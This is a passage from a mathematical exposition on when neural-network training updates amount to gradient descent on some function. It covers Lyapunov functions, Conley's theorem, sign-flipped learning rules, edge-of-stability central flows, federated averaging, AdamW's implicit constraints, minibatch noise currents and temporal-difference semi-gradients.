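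An inward spiral can have a strict Lyapunov function without having a metric at its rest point. Let the update field be (a + b, b − a), whose Jacobian has eigenvalues 1 ± i. The function (a² + b²)/2 falls at the rate a² + b², so it is a strict Lyapunov function. The angle between the update and the negative gradient is 45 degrees everywhere except the origin, so a metric with condition number 5.8 exists at every other point. But this metric rotates as the parameters circle, and it has no limit at the origin. Training still converges, but the rule that parameters approach a non-degenerate minimum without circling it no longer holds. According to Bárta, such spirals are common in second-order equations with damping. A swinging pendulum with a little friction is a familiar example.

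Brooks and Maas give an example from outside machine learning in which this condition separates reversible from non-reversible Markov chains. A Markov chain jumps at random among a finite set of states, and over time the probabilities of the states approach a stationary distribution. The relative entropy, which measures how far the current probabilities are from the stationary ones, falls throughout. Earlier work that they cite shows that the motion is natural gradient descent on relative entropy only if the chain is reversible, meaning that in the long run each jump is as frequent as its reverse. A chain that steps clockwise round three states at rate 1 is not reversible. The matrix that governs its probabilities has eigenvalues −1.5 ± 0.87i, so by Bárta's test no other smooth function would work either.

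### Closed orbits and Conley's theorem

A closed orbit, a path that returns to its starting point without stopping, rules out any strict Lyapunov function. Such a function would have to decrease all the way round the orbit and yet return to its starting value, which is also why descent on a single loss cannot cycle. The field (b, −a), which arises when two players with directly opposed losses train against each other, moves the parameters in circles forever, so it is not gradient descent on any function under any metric.

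A closed orbit need not rule out a decreasing function elsewhere in the parameter space. Let r² = a² + b², and suppose that training changes a at the rate a(1 − r²) − b and b at the rate b(1 − r²) + a. Every path that starts away from the origin approaches the circle r = 1 and keeps going round. The function (1 − r²)² falls at the rate 4r²(1 − r²)², which is positive except at the origin and on the circle. Everywhere else, Shoji's formula gives a metric as before.

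In 1978 Charles Conley proved that every continuous flow on a compact space has a continuous function that falls along every path outside the chain-recurrent set and is constant on each path inside it. Chain recurrence is a broad notion of a cycle. A point is chain-recurrent if, for every ε > 0, we can return to it by following the motion for long stretches and making a jump smaller than ε after each one. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) compares the jumps to round-off errors that an adversary controls. Rest points and closed orbits are chain-recurrent, and so is some more complicated motion, including chaotic motion that keeps returning close to where it has been.

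Parameter space is not compact, but later work extends Conley's theorem. In *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative*, Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2021) obtain a complete Lyapunov function for a differential equation on any open set of Euclidean space, and the function is as smooth as the equation's vector field. *Notes on Chain Recurrence* (2017) covers discrete steps on a compact space, if each step is continuous and has a continuous inverse. Liu (2007), in *The random case of Conley's theorem*, proves a version for random systems.

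By Conley's theorem, every smooth update field has a function that decreases along trajectories outside the chain-recurrent set. This doesn't help with pure rotation, because every point is chain-recurrent and the function is constant. The theorem is therefore more informative for training procedures with smaller chain-recurrent sets.

### Is the repair empty?

One objection is that calling the update steepest descent on V only restates that the update lowers V. We had to know that V falls before we could build the metric, and the metric contains F.

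The objection is correct about the formula. We need F at a point to compute M there, so M can't help us predict F. Shoji and colleagues take their result to support the idea that "the gradient is fundamental to all learning processes". But their proof requires only that the loss falls, so it would also apply to an update found by trial and error, without using a gradient.

The function is also not unique. Both L and φ fall under −F, but they rank networks differently. L is 2.5 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (1, −1), whereas φ is 1 at (1, 1) and 3 at (1, −1). If these were two saved copies of a network, we couldn't tell which was further along just from knowing that training is natural gradient descent on something. Giesl and colleagues show that on any closed and bounded region that contains no chain-recurrent points, we can choose the rate at which the function falls at each point, and a suitable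 function exists. If we choose a rate of one unit per unit of time, the function's decrease during training only measures elapsed time, and it need not have anything to do with how well the network performs.

Still, the claim that some function falls at every moment can be false, and a single closed orbit refutes it. The further claim that a continuous metric extends to the rest point can also be false, as the spiral shows. A metric is also informative if we can write it down without looking at the update at each point. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) is the same everywhere, and from it and φ we can derive the whole motion, in which p and q decay independently, one twice as fast as the other. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a metric fitted to the update point by point.

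Near a stable rest point, we can compute a suitable function instead of having to know it beforehand. For linear motion dθ/dt = −Jθ in which every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part, the equation PJ + JᵀP = I has a positive definite solution P, and θ · Pθ falls at the rate ‖θ‖². For F, this function is a²/2 − ab/3 + b²/3. Shoji and colleagues use the same method in a numerical experiment on a linear system with an asymmetric matrix. For a large network, though, P would be too large to store, as the full Jacobian is.

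### Averaging the loss over a window

Under Shoji and colleagues' looser criterion, the loss only has to be lower after some fixed time m. To bring this case under their theorem, they replace the loss by its average over the next m units of training:

L_avg(t) = (1/m) ∫ₜ^(t+m) L(s) ds

The average of the loss L over the interval from t to t + m has derivative (L(t + m) − L(t))/m, which is negative by assumption. The paper then treats this averaged loss as the function that training descends.

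The average is a legitimate function of the parameters if the update depends only on the parameters and the assumption holds from every starting point other than a rest point. But to evaluate it at θ, we have to train from θ for a time m and record the losses along the way, so both the function and the metric now come from the update. The average still doesn't help with a closed orbit, because a closed orbit violates the assumption. The average loss over a whole lap is the same wherever the lap starts, so the loss can't be lower m units later at every point of the orbit.

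For the inward spiral, averaging the loss over a long enough window gives a Lyapunov function. Take the loss (a² + 9b²)/2, which is 6.5 at (2, 1) and rising at a rate of 3. After a time π, the parameters have made half a turn and shrunk by a factor of 23, and the loss has fallen by a factor of about 535, to 0.012. The loss falls by the same factor from every starting point, so its average over a window of length π is a Lyapunov function. A window of length 0.1 is too short, since the loss at its end is 6.72, which is above its starting value. Even with the long window, the Jacobian at the origin has complex eigenvalues, so no metric that is continuous there makes the flow gradient descent on the averaged loss.

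A downward trend in one recorded run is much weaker evidence. Any smooth path that never crosses itself has some function that falls along it, such as the time remaining. Shoji and colleagues trained a linear network on handwritten digits by feedback alignment, a method that sends errors backwards through fixed random weights instead of the network's own. The loss rose at some steps but its average fell, so the window assumption was reasonable for that run. The existence of the metrics they computed then follows by algebra.

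The theorem also allows the loss to depend on time, by adding t to the list of parameters. If we place no restriction on the loss, this removes the theorem's remaining content, because the function −t falls at rate 1 under every update, including pure rotation. Every update then becomes natural gradient descent on −t. The result is meaningful only if we choose the time-varying loss for independent reasons.

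### Learning rules with flipped signs

These distinctions matter for the sign-flipped rule in *Curl Descent*, which multiplies each weight's gradient-descent update by +1 or −1, depending on which neuron the weight comes from. For the two-weight network with a target s > 0, the loss is ½(s − w₁w₂)². Flipping the sign for the second weight gives

dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)

dw₂/dt = −w₁(s − w₁w₂)

The Jacobian of this motion has rows (−w₂², s − 2w₁w₂) and (2w₁w₂ − s, w₁²). On the solution curve w₁w₂ = s, its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² − w₂², so the half of the solutions with |w₁| > |w₂| become unstable, while those with |w₂| > |w₁| stay stable. At the origin the eigenvalues are ±is. The origin is a centre, which nearby weights orbit forever, whereas under gradient descent it is a saddle.

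The quantity w₁² + w₂² never changes, so each path stays on a circle around the origin and stops only if that circle meets the solution curve. The curve comes closest to the origin at (√s, √s), so every circle with w₁² + w₂² < 2s misses it and is a closed orbit. *Curl Descent* places the boundary at w₁² + w₂² = s, but a circle of that size does not reach the curve. With s = 1, weights that start at (0.5, 0.5) go round forever, while the loss moves between 0.28 and 0.78. From (2, 1), the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.125 and then falls to zero as the weights reach an exact solution near (0.46, 2.19).

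*Curl Descent* gives two reasons why Shoji's theorem does not cover this rule. The first is that the matrix multiplying the gradient has both positive and negative eigenvalues, so it is not a metric. This only rules out natural gradient descent on the original loss. On each circle with w₁² + w₂² > 2s, attracting and repelling rest points alternate, so we can construct another function that decreases from each repelling point to the attracting points next to it. The second reason, that the rule has periodic orbits, is decisive because no function can keep decreasing along a path that returns to its starting point.

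Conley's theorem gives no information about the two-weight network as a whole, because every setting of the weights is chain-recurrent and Conley's function is therefore constant. On the wider circles, the flow carries the weights to the stable half of the solution curve. Every point on the curve is at rest, so small jumps can then move the weights along it, through (√s, √s) or its mirror image, to the unstable half. From there, the flow carries them away again.

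For larger networks, *Curl Descent* studies a linear student network with one hidden layer that learns to copy a teacher of the same shape. The calculation assumes random Gaussian weights and very wide layers, and asks when the solutions lose their stability. The answer depends on which layer has the flipped signs:

| | Flipped signs in the hidden layer | Flipped signs in the readout layer |
|---|---|---|
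| Solutions lose stability | when the ratio of inputs to hidden neurons exceeds about 0.3, almost regardless of how many signs are flipped | depending strongly on the fraction flipped, and at the latest when it exceeds one half |
| Beyond the threshold, in simulation | chaotic weights and high test error | often low test error, as the weights move to other solutions |

The simulations used 220 input and hidden neurons in total. The weights were rescaled to their initial size after every pass through the data, which changes the update, so the simulated procedure isn't exactly the one in the calculation. With flipped signs in the readout layer, a perturbation of 10⁻¹⁵ was enough to push the weights off an unstable solution. The loss spiked, then fell as the weights settled at a stable solution.

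The faster runs came from networks with a tanh non-linearity, 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons. Flipping the sign of the learning rule for one of the 1,010 weights made learning faster than gradient descent, and the advantage was statistically significant with 500 or more training examples. The advantage shrank as the sign was flipped for more of the readout weights, but it persisted with up to half of them flipped. When the teacher's function was complex enough, both rules did equally badly. These tasks are all small and synthetic, so they are weak evidence that flipping signs would speed up training in a practical network.

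In the larger networks, the loss decreased in every run that *Curl Descent* reports with flipped signs on only a minority of the readout neurons. Other starting weights might still cycle, as small weights do in the two-weight network. So it is not known whether the larger networks have a Lyapunov function, even though their updates fail the symmetry test.

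## Supervised training of one network: kinks, finite steps, optimisers and noise

In ordinary supervised training, unlike with the sign-flipped rule, we know from the start which function training is meant to reduce. It is the average loss L, and its gradient is the expected minibatch gradient. A real run still differs from gradient flow on L because networks have kinks, steps have finite length, optimisers rescale the gradient and minibatches add noise.

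### Kinks

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. The slope is 0 for negative z, 1 for positive z and undefined at the kink, z = 0, where software usually uses 0. This convention can give the wrong slope even for a function without a kink. For example, max(0, z) − max(0, −z) equals z, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but at z = 0 backpropagation uses a slope of 0 for both terms and returns 0.

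The Clarke subgradient, the usual extension of the gradient to functions with kinks, doesn't cover this case. At a given point, it consists of the limits of gradients at nearby points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. At z = 0, it contains every number from 0 to 1 for max(0, z) but only 1 for the function z, so the 0 that backpropagation returned for z is not a subgradient. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, trace the problem to the chain rule, because combining subgradients of the parts can give vectors that are not subgradients of the whole.

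Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, solve this with a *conservative field* D, which assigns a set of vectors to each θ instead of a single vector. D must pass the loop test, meaning that the work round every closed loop is zero whichever vector we use from the set at each point. It must also meet some technical conditions, for example that the sets are bounded and never empty. In the example, D contains 1 everywhere and also 0 at z = 0. The extra value doesn't change the work along any path, because a path that crosses z = 0 spends no time there, and a path that stays there does no work.

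A conservative field has a potential L, and along any reasonably smooth path

dL/dt = v · dθ/dt for every v in D(θ)

at almost every moment. If training moves along −v for some v in D, then dL/dt = −‖v‖², just as in gradient flow. Bolte and Pauwels prove that D contains only the ordinary gradient at almost every θ, and that automatic differentiation returns members of a conservative field for a class of functions that includes standard networks. Descent on the original loss therefore survives the kinks. The price is that there can be false rest points. At z = 0 in the example, backpropagation returns 0 although the function is not at a minimum, so a run that landed exactly there would stop.

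Schechtman and Schreuder use conservative fields to study training after the network has classified every example correctly. They consider two-class problems with an exponential or logistic loss. In the networks they study, such as ReLU networks without biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a power of that number. The loss can then approach zero only if the weights grow without limit. The classifications depend only on the direction of the weight vector.

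They show that, late in training, this direction approximately follows a conservative field of a second function, the normalised margin, which is not written into the program. The normalised margin is the network's output on its worst-classified example, with the weights scaled to length 1 and the sign chosen so that correct answers are positive. The direction climbs this margin and approaches the set of its critical points, which need not be maxima. The result covers minibatches with a constant step size, but it assumes that the margin stays positive.

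### Finite steps

Gradient descent satisfies the gradient claim exactly at any step size η, because each step is −η∇L(θ). But long steps can make the descent claim fail, and they take the parameters off the path of gradient flow. Backward error analysis is a method from numerical analysis for finding a different flow that passes through the points that gradient descent visits.

Write g for ∇L and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. Try the flow dθ/dt = −g + ηf, with f unknown. As θ moves, g changes at the rate −Hg to leading order, so the flow's acceleration is Hg. After a time η, the flow has reached

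θ − ηg + η²(f + ½Hg)

plus terms of order η³. A gradient descent step reaches θ − ηg, so f must be −½Hg. The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, which means that the new flow is

dθ/dt = −∇(L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²)

Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this flow for neural networks in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*. The first correction is also a gradient, so to this order gradient descent is gradient flow on a slightly different loss, which adds a penalty where the original loss is steep.

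In the one-parameter model from the first section, with L = (w − 3)² + 1, a step of size η = 0.1 takes w from 0 to 0.6, while gradient flow on L reaches about 0.544. For this step size, the modified loss is 1.1(w − 3)² + 1, and gradient flow on it reaches 0.592.

The penalty can change which solution training finds. One example is the two-weight network with loss ½(s − w₁w₂)², now trained by ordinary gradient descent. Gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, but each gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − η²(s − w₁w₂)², which brings the two weights closer in size. Starting from (2, 1) with s = 1, gradient flow ends at a solution where w₁² + w₂² is 3.61, and gradient descent with η = 0.2 ends at one where it is 3.51. Barrett and Dherin observed the same tendency in this model. In networks trained on images of digits and objects, they found that larger learning rates led to flatter solutions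 with higher test accuracy.

Their theory covers only full-batch steps. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) extends it to minibatches, where each step follows the gradient flow on that batch's loss plus η/4 times its squared gradient norm.

At the next order, the correction is no longer a gradient in general. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability in deep learning*, give it as

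−η²(⅓H²g + (1/12)q), where qᵢ = Σⱼₖ gⱼgₖ ∂³L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ∂θₖ

The gradient of g · Hg is 2H²g + q, so the bracket equals one twelfth of that gradient plus ⅙H²g. The bracket is therefore a gradient exactly when H²g is, which requires the Jacobian of H²g to be symmetric. That Jacobian is the sum of two symmetric matrices and the product HK, where K is the rate at which H changes as θ moves along g. Since H and K are both symmetric, HK is symmetric only if HK = KH.

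For a quadratic loss, H is constant, so K is zero and the correction is a gradient. In the two-weight network, the off-diagonal entries of HK differ by 2(w₁w₂ − s)(w₂⁴ − w₁⁴), which is zero only if the network is exactly right or the two weights are equal in size. At (2, 1), with s = 1 and η = 0.01, the rotational part is tiny, because the flow's two cross derivatives are each about 3 and differ by only 0.0005.

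Rosca and colleagues also sum the terms of every order that contain no third or higher derivatives. This gives the *principal flow*, which multiplies the component of g along each eigenvector of H by log(1 − ηλ)/(ηλ), where λ is the curvature in that direction. If λ is above 1/η, the logarithm's argument is negative and the flow becomes complex. A real flow can't reproduce gradient descent there. With a single parameter, gradient descent can jump across a minimum, but a real flow would have to pass through the minimum and would stop there. On quadratic losses, the principal flow matches gradient descent exactly, even when gradient descent diverges.

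### The edge of stability

Along a direction with curvature λ, where the loss is ½λx², a gradient descent step with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. The one-parameter model has curvature 2, so its loss rises when the step size is above 1, as it did at 1.1.

Full-batch training can succeed without keeping the *sharpness* κ, the largest eigenvalue of H, below 2/η. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe how the sharpness tends to rise until it passes 2/η. The weights then oscillate more and more widely along the sharpest direction, and the loss goes up. The run moves to a place with lower sharpness instead of diverging, the oscillations shrink, and the cycle begins again. Researchers call this regime the *edge of stability*.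 In a vision transformer (a type of image network) that they trained with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 2/η = 200 at about step 2,900, and a second curvature reached the same value at about step 3,600. The loss rose and fell from step to step but dropped over longer stretches.

A third-order expansion explains why the sharpness comes back down. Suppose the weights oscillate about a point w along the sharpest direction u, with displacement x. The gradient they encounter is

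∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + κxu + ½x²∇κ

As the weights oscillate, the second term changes sign with x and averages out. The third term keeps the same sign, so the weights descend the sharpness as well as the loss.

Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillations to obtain a *central flow*, a smooth path for the average weights:

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇κ)

Here σ² is the mean of x². At the edge, only one value of σ² holds the sharpness at 2/η, and with that value the second term cancels the component of ∇L along ∇κ. The central flow is therefore steepest descent on L within the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. When the plain gradient would carry the weights out of this region, the flow moves along the boundary instead. The loss along this path falls at a rate of η times the squared length of the remaining gradient, so it never rises. A larger η speeds up the flow but shrinks the region.

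The loss L therefore still measures progress if we evaluate it at the average weights. The loss at the actual weights is higher because they lie on the walls of a valley, while their average lies near the floor. As a result, when two checkpoints are a few steps apart, the later one can have the higher loss even if the loss at the average weights has fallen.

In experiments on several architectures, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues found that the η/4 correction gives only a slight improvement below the threshold and fails at the edge. This counts against Barrett and Dherin's suggestion that their approximation holds over much of the range of commonly used learning rates. The central flow becomes less accurate at large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss, and its derivation is informal. *The Multiple Timescales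 of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) makes the assumptions explicit by obtaining the central flow as the formal limit of gradient descent on a loss of the form f + εh as ε goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues leave the corresponding flow for minibatch training as an open problem.

### Several steps counted as one

A single gradient descent step passes the symmetry test, but two steps taken together usually fail it. Let H be the Hessian at θ and H′ the Hessian after one step. The combined update is η∇L(θ) + η∇L(θ − η∇L(θ)), and its Jacobian is

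η(H + H′) − η²H′H

This is symmetric only if H and H′ commute. In the two-weight network at (2, 1), with s = 1 and η = 0.1, the off-diagonal entries are 0.403 and 0.375. The asymmetry is harmless in ordinary training, because a loss that falls at each step also falls over two steps. It can do harm when someone combines several steps on one loss with several steps on another.

Federated averaging trains one model on data that stay on many separate devices, called clients. A server sends out its current weights, each client takes k gradient descent steps on its own loss, and the server averages the results. With k = 1, this is gradient descent on the average client loss. For larger k, the server's update is still the gradient of some function whenever each client's k-step update is a gradient. *Iterated Vector Fields and Conservatism, with Applications to Federated Learning* (Charles and Rush,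 2021) calls this function a surrogate loss, and proves that the condition on the clients' updates holds for quadratic losses, and for logistic regression if the examples' feature vectors are orthogonal to one another.

The surrogate loss can have its minimum in a different place from the average loss. Suppose two clients have the losses w²/2 and 9(w − 1)²/2, whose average is lowest at w = 0.9. In ten local steps of size 0.1, the first client moves 65% of the way to its own minimum and the second moves practically all the way. The surrogate loss weights the clients' minima by these fractions, so the server settles at about 0.61. Training therefore minimises the surrogate loss rather than the average loss that the engineers intended.

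Convexity doesn't guarantee a surrogate loss. Charles and Rush show that the gradient maps of eˣ and e^(x+y) each remain gradients when applied repeatedly, but the gradient map of eˣ + e^(x+y) is no longer a gradient when applied twice. They also show that the cross derivatives of two gradient descent steps on x²y are equal, as a gradient's must be, only where x = 0 or x² = 2y².

They also construct two clients for which the server's weights move in closed orbits. Each client's loss is the sum of two quadratic bowls with flat tops, and the clients take many local steps while the server takes small ones. Federated averaging can therefore fail even the descent claim, although every client only follows a gradient. This two-parameter example was built to cycle, so it doesn't show how often real systems do.

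Sharpness-aware minimisation also evaluates one gradient at a point that depends on another. It aims to find weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, by minimising the highest loss within a distance ρ of θ. That highest loss is itself a function of θ. Where the worst point is unique, the function's gradient is ∇L at that point, with no extra term for how the point moves with θ. But finding the worst point takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm takes a single step uphill and uses ∇L there. This point only approximates the worst one, so ignoring its dependence on θ now acts as a stop-gradient.

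In the simplest version of sharpness-aware minimisation, the uphill step is ρ∇L(θ) and the Jacobian of the update is H⁺ + ρH⁺H, where H and H⁺ are the Hessians at θ and at the uphill point. This Jacobian is symmetric only if the two Hessians commute. At (2, 1) in the two-weight network, with ρ = 0.1, its off-diagonal entries are 6.09 and 5.77, so it is not symmetric. The usual version fixes the length of the uphill step, which changes these values but doesn't make the Jacobian symmetric. To first order in ρ, the simple version is still gradient descent on L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖², and for quadratic losses this is exact.

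### Momentum, Adam and weight decay

An optimiser with momentum moves along a running average of past gradients. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, treat this as the motion of a particle with mass m and friction γ:

m d²θ/dt² + γ dθ/dt = −∇L + noise

Without the noise, the sum of L and the kinetic energy (m/2)‖dθ/dt‖² changes at the rate −γ‖dθ/dt‖², so it never rises, although L alone can. If friction is weak, the weights spiral into a minimum, and no metric that is continuous there makes this motion steepest descent.

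Adam, a standard optimiser for large networks, also divides each parameter's average gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. If we replace the two averages with the current gradient gᵢ and its square, parameter i moves by −ηgᵢ/(|gᵢ| + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. This is natural gradient descent on L with a diagonal metric whose entries are |gᵢ| + ε, so the simplified optimiser is scalar-reducible in the weak sense. Finite steps have a different effect on Adam than on plain gradient descent. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives a correction that involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The correction typically works against reducing this sum, rather than penalising it.

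Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step. In plain gradient descent, subtracting ηλθ, where λ now stands for the strength of the decay, is the same as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. In AdamW, which is Adam with *decoupled* weight decay, the optimiser subtracts ηλθ separately, without rescaling it as it rescales the gradient. The two are then no longer equivalent. At a rest point of full-batch training the running averages have settled, so

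gᵢ/(|gᵢ| + ε) + λθᵢ = 0 for every i

The first term lies between −1 and 1, which keeps |θᵢ| below 1/λ. As ε goes to zero, two cases remain. Either gᵢ is zero and θᵢ lies anywhere in the allowed range, or θᵢ sits at one end of the range and descent on L would push it further out. These are the first-order conditions for a constrained problem:

minimise L(θ) subject to |θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every i

For the one-parameter loss (w − 3)² + 1 and λ = 0.1, gradient descent with the squared penalty settles at w = 2.86. AdamW's rest point is w = 3, the minimum of the loss itself, because 3 is below its limit of 10. With λ = 0.5, gradient descent with the penalty settles at 2.4, and AdamW's rest point is 2 because the limit is now 2 and keeps it from reaching 3.

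For positive ε, the rest points are those of L plus the barrier

ε Σᵢ [−(1/λ) ln(1 − λ|θᵢ|) − |θᵢ|]

which grows without bound as any weight approaches its limit. Inside the limits, L plus the barrier also falls along every path of the simplified optimiser. To see this, write h(z) = z/(|z| + ε) and let r be the barrier's slope for one parameter. Then λθᵢ equals h(r), so the parameter contributes (gᵢ + r)(h(gᵢ) + h(r)) to the rate of fall. This is never negative, because h is an increasing function with h(−z) = −h(z).

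Minibatches change the result because their noise adds to the average squared gradient. If noise of typical size nᵢ dominates that average, the rest condition becomes roughly gᵢ + λnᵢθᵢ = 0, which is the condition for a squared penalty with a separate strength, λnᵢ, for each parameter. The left side is the gradient of a fixed function if the nᵢ are constant, but usually not if they vary with the weights. The constrained problem limits weights to a size of 10 when λ = 0.1, but most weights in a trained network are far smaller, so the noisy condition is probably a better guide to practice.

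### Where minibatch noise takes the weights

With a constant step size the noise never dies away, so the weights keep wandering. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, study where they spend their time. They model training as gradient flow with random kicks:

dθ = −∇L dt + √(2TC) dW

C is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, W is Brownian motion, and T, which acts as a temperature, is the step size divided by twice the batch size. After a long time, the probability of finding the weights near θ is proportional to e^(−Φ(θ)/T), where Φ is a noise-induced potential. The weights are most often found where Φ is low. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that Φ is the loss only if the noise is isotropic, meaning that C is the same multiple of the identity everywhere.

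A quadratic example shows how the two can differ. Let L = (x² + 3y²)/2, and suppose that half the batches add x + y to this loss and half subtract it. Every kick then moves x and y by equal amounts. In units where T and the entries of C are 1, the potential is

Φ = 2x² − 6xy + 6y²

Its minimum is still the origin, but the weights spread out along a tilted valley that L doesn't have. They also circle the origin in a steady current, with average velocity (−3x + 6y, −2x + 3y). A kick moves them out along the diagonal, and they come back by a curved route because y decays three times as fast as x. The expected update is a gradient at every point, so this rotation comes entirely from the noise.

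Noise that isn't isotropic doesn't always produce such a current, although Chaudhari and Soatto infer one from it. If L is (x² + y²)/2 and the noise is constant but stronger along x, the weights spread further along x but no current flows. Near a minimum with constant noise, a current flows only if C and the Hessian don't commute. When a model that predicts probabilities fits the data perfectly, a standard identity makes C equal to the Hessian at the minimum, so the two commute. The long-run distribution nearby is then round, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that the local potential near an optimum resembles an isotropic quadratic.

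There is strong evidence that real noise is far from isotropic. Chaudhari and Soatto measured C in small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on standard image sets, and found that its rank was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of parameters. The rank hardly changed between the 20% point and the end of training. A low rank is unavoidable in large networks, because the rank of C is always less than the number of training examples. With a billion parameters and a million examples, it cannot exceed 0.1% of the number of parameters.

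The evidence for loops is weaker. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data. They found slow periodic components and long-lasting correlations in the weights, which they interpreted as signs of closed loops. But weights that drift slowly back to a minimum along nearly flat directions would also show long-lasting correlations, even without a loop.

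Their illustration of a limit cycle has a more basic problem, which is that the field they call ∇f is not the gradient of any loss, because its cross derivatives are unequal at the origin. They start from a potential with two wells, add a force that circles the origin, and call the negative of the total force ∇f. If the added force is strong enough, the motion settles into a cycle around the saddle point between the wells. The noise in this example is isotropic, so by their own theorem Φ would have to equal the loss, but this field has no loss for Φ to equal. The example shows that a field with a rotational part can cycle, but it doesn't show that minibatch training on a loss does.

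The theory also assumes that a long-run distribution exists and is unique. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) proves, under its own conditions, that at least one exists even when the noise is missing in some directions, but it proves uniqueness only for a version of training with extra Gaussian noise at each step. The theory further assumes that the circulating force has zero divergence. Chaudhari and Soatto call such a force conservative, although it is not the gradient of a potential, which is what the term usually means. The force in their two-well example does not have zero divergence.

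Later work supports part of Chaudhari and Soatto's conclusion. They argue that the most likely weights can be far from the critical points of L, where its gradient is zero. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) uses large-deviations theory, which describes rare events, to show that with small steps, training in the long run visits the critical region of L exponentially more often than any other region. The noise still affects which critical points training favours, because this depends on an energy that combines the loss with the statistics of the noise. The shift that Chaudhari and Soatto predict grows with the ratio of step size to batch size, so the two results may conflict only at larger steps.

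Researchers also disagree about the noise model. Some have reported gradient noise with such heavy tails that its variance might be infinite, which would undermine the equation's assumption of Gaussian noise. Wu and colleagues argue that the variance is finite and that the heavy tails come from batches too small for the central limit theorem to take effect. In their experiments, the noise became closer to Gaussian as the batch size increased. Cohen and colleagues point out that as the batch grows to the full data set, these equations turn into gradient flow, which describes training poorly at the edge of stability.

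Isotropic noise is still a common simplification, despite the measurements. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) uses it to derive explicit long-run distributions for networks whose output doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. Persistent currents are now part of the standard account. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) attributes them to uneven noise and flat directions in the loss. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, adds that they can continue after the loss has levelled off. According to the review, most rigorous results still concern the continuous-time approximation, but exact long-run distributions now exist for one simple class, diagonal linear networks.

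### Which departures are largest

These results come from different networks and different kinds of training, so any ranking is partly a judgement. Adam changes the update itself the most. A simplified version of Adam keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries. If those entries were independent normal numbers, this would turn the update by about 37 degrees, however small the step. The weights would follow a different path, but L still falls in this simplified version.

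The edge of stability probably comes second. It pushes full-batch training far from the gradient flow path and keeps the average weights out of regions with sharpness above 2/η, though L still falls along the central flow. Minibatch noise comes third. It makes the loss jump at every step and keeps it above its minimum, but the noise-induced potential describes a steady state that ordinary runs may never reach. Chaudhari and Soatto note that practitioners train deep networks for only a few passes through the data.

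The η/4 correction is even smaller, judging by how little it improved the match in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. The terms that rule out a potential come from Hessians that don't commute, and they are of order η² when one network trains on one loss. They become important in federated averaging, where each client takes many steps before the server averages the weights. Kinks matter least, because backpropagation returns the true gradient at almost every setting of the weights.

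## Updates that treat a moving target as fixed

In supervised training, the correct answers stay the same while the network changes. Other procedures have no list of correct answers, so the network computes its own targets, which change whenever the weights change. Programmers usually wrap the target in a stop-gradient, which removes part of the derivative, as it did in the two-parameter example.

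### Temporal-difference learning

The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward that a policy can expect from that state onwards, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step of delay. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. If the policy moves from s to s′ and collects a reward r, then V(s) is the average of r + γV(s′). Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses this relation to train a network V_θ. After each move, the weights change by

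θ ← θ + η[r + γV_θ(s′) − V_θ(s)]∇V_θ(s)

This update pulls the estimate V_θ(s) towards the target r + γV_θ(s′). The target also depends on θ, but the update omits the target's derivative, so researchers call it a *semi-gradient*. *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026) points out that most deep reinforcement learning, including the standard algorithms DQN, SAC and PPO, still relies on semi-gradients.

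The symmetry test is easiest to apply to a linear model, V_θ(s) = φ(s) · θ, where φ(s) is a fixed list of features of the state. Averaged over the states that the policy visits in the long run, the update field is F(θ) = Jθ − b, with

J = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ

Here Φ has one row of features per state, D is the diagonal matrix of each state's share of visits, P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and b is the average of rφ(s). The rotational part of J is

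A = (γ/2)Φᵀ(PᵀD − DP)Φ

The entries of DP are the long-run frequencies of moves from one state to another. If the chain is reversible, each move is as frequent as its reverse, so DP is symmetric and A is zero for any choice of features. With *tabular* values, where each state has its own parameter and Φ is the identity, A is zero only if the chain is reversible. With fewer features than states, A can happen to be zero even if the chain is not reversible, and with a single feature A is always zero.

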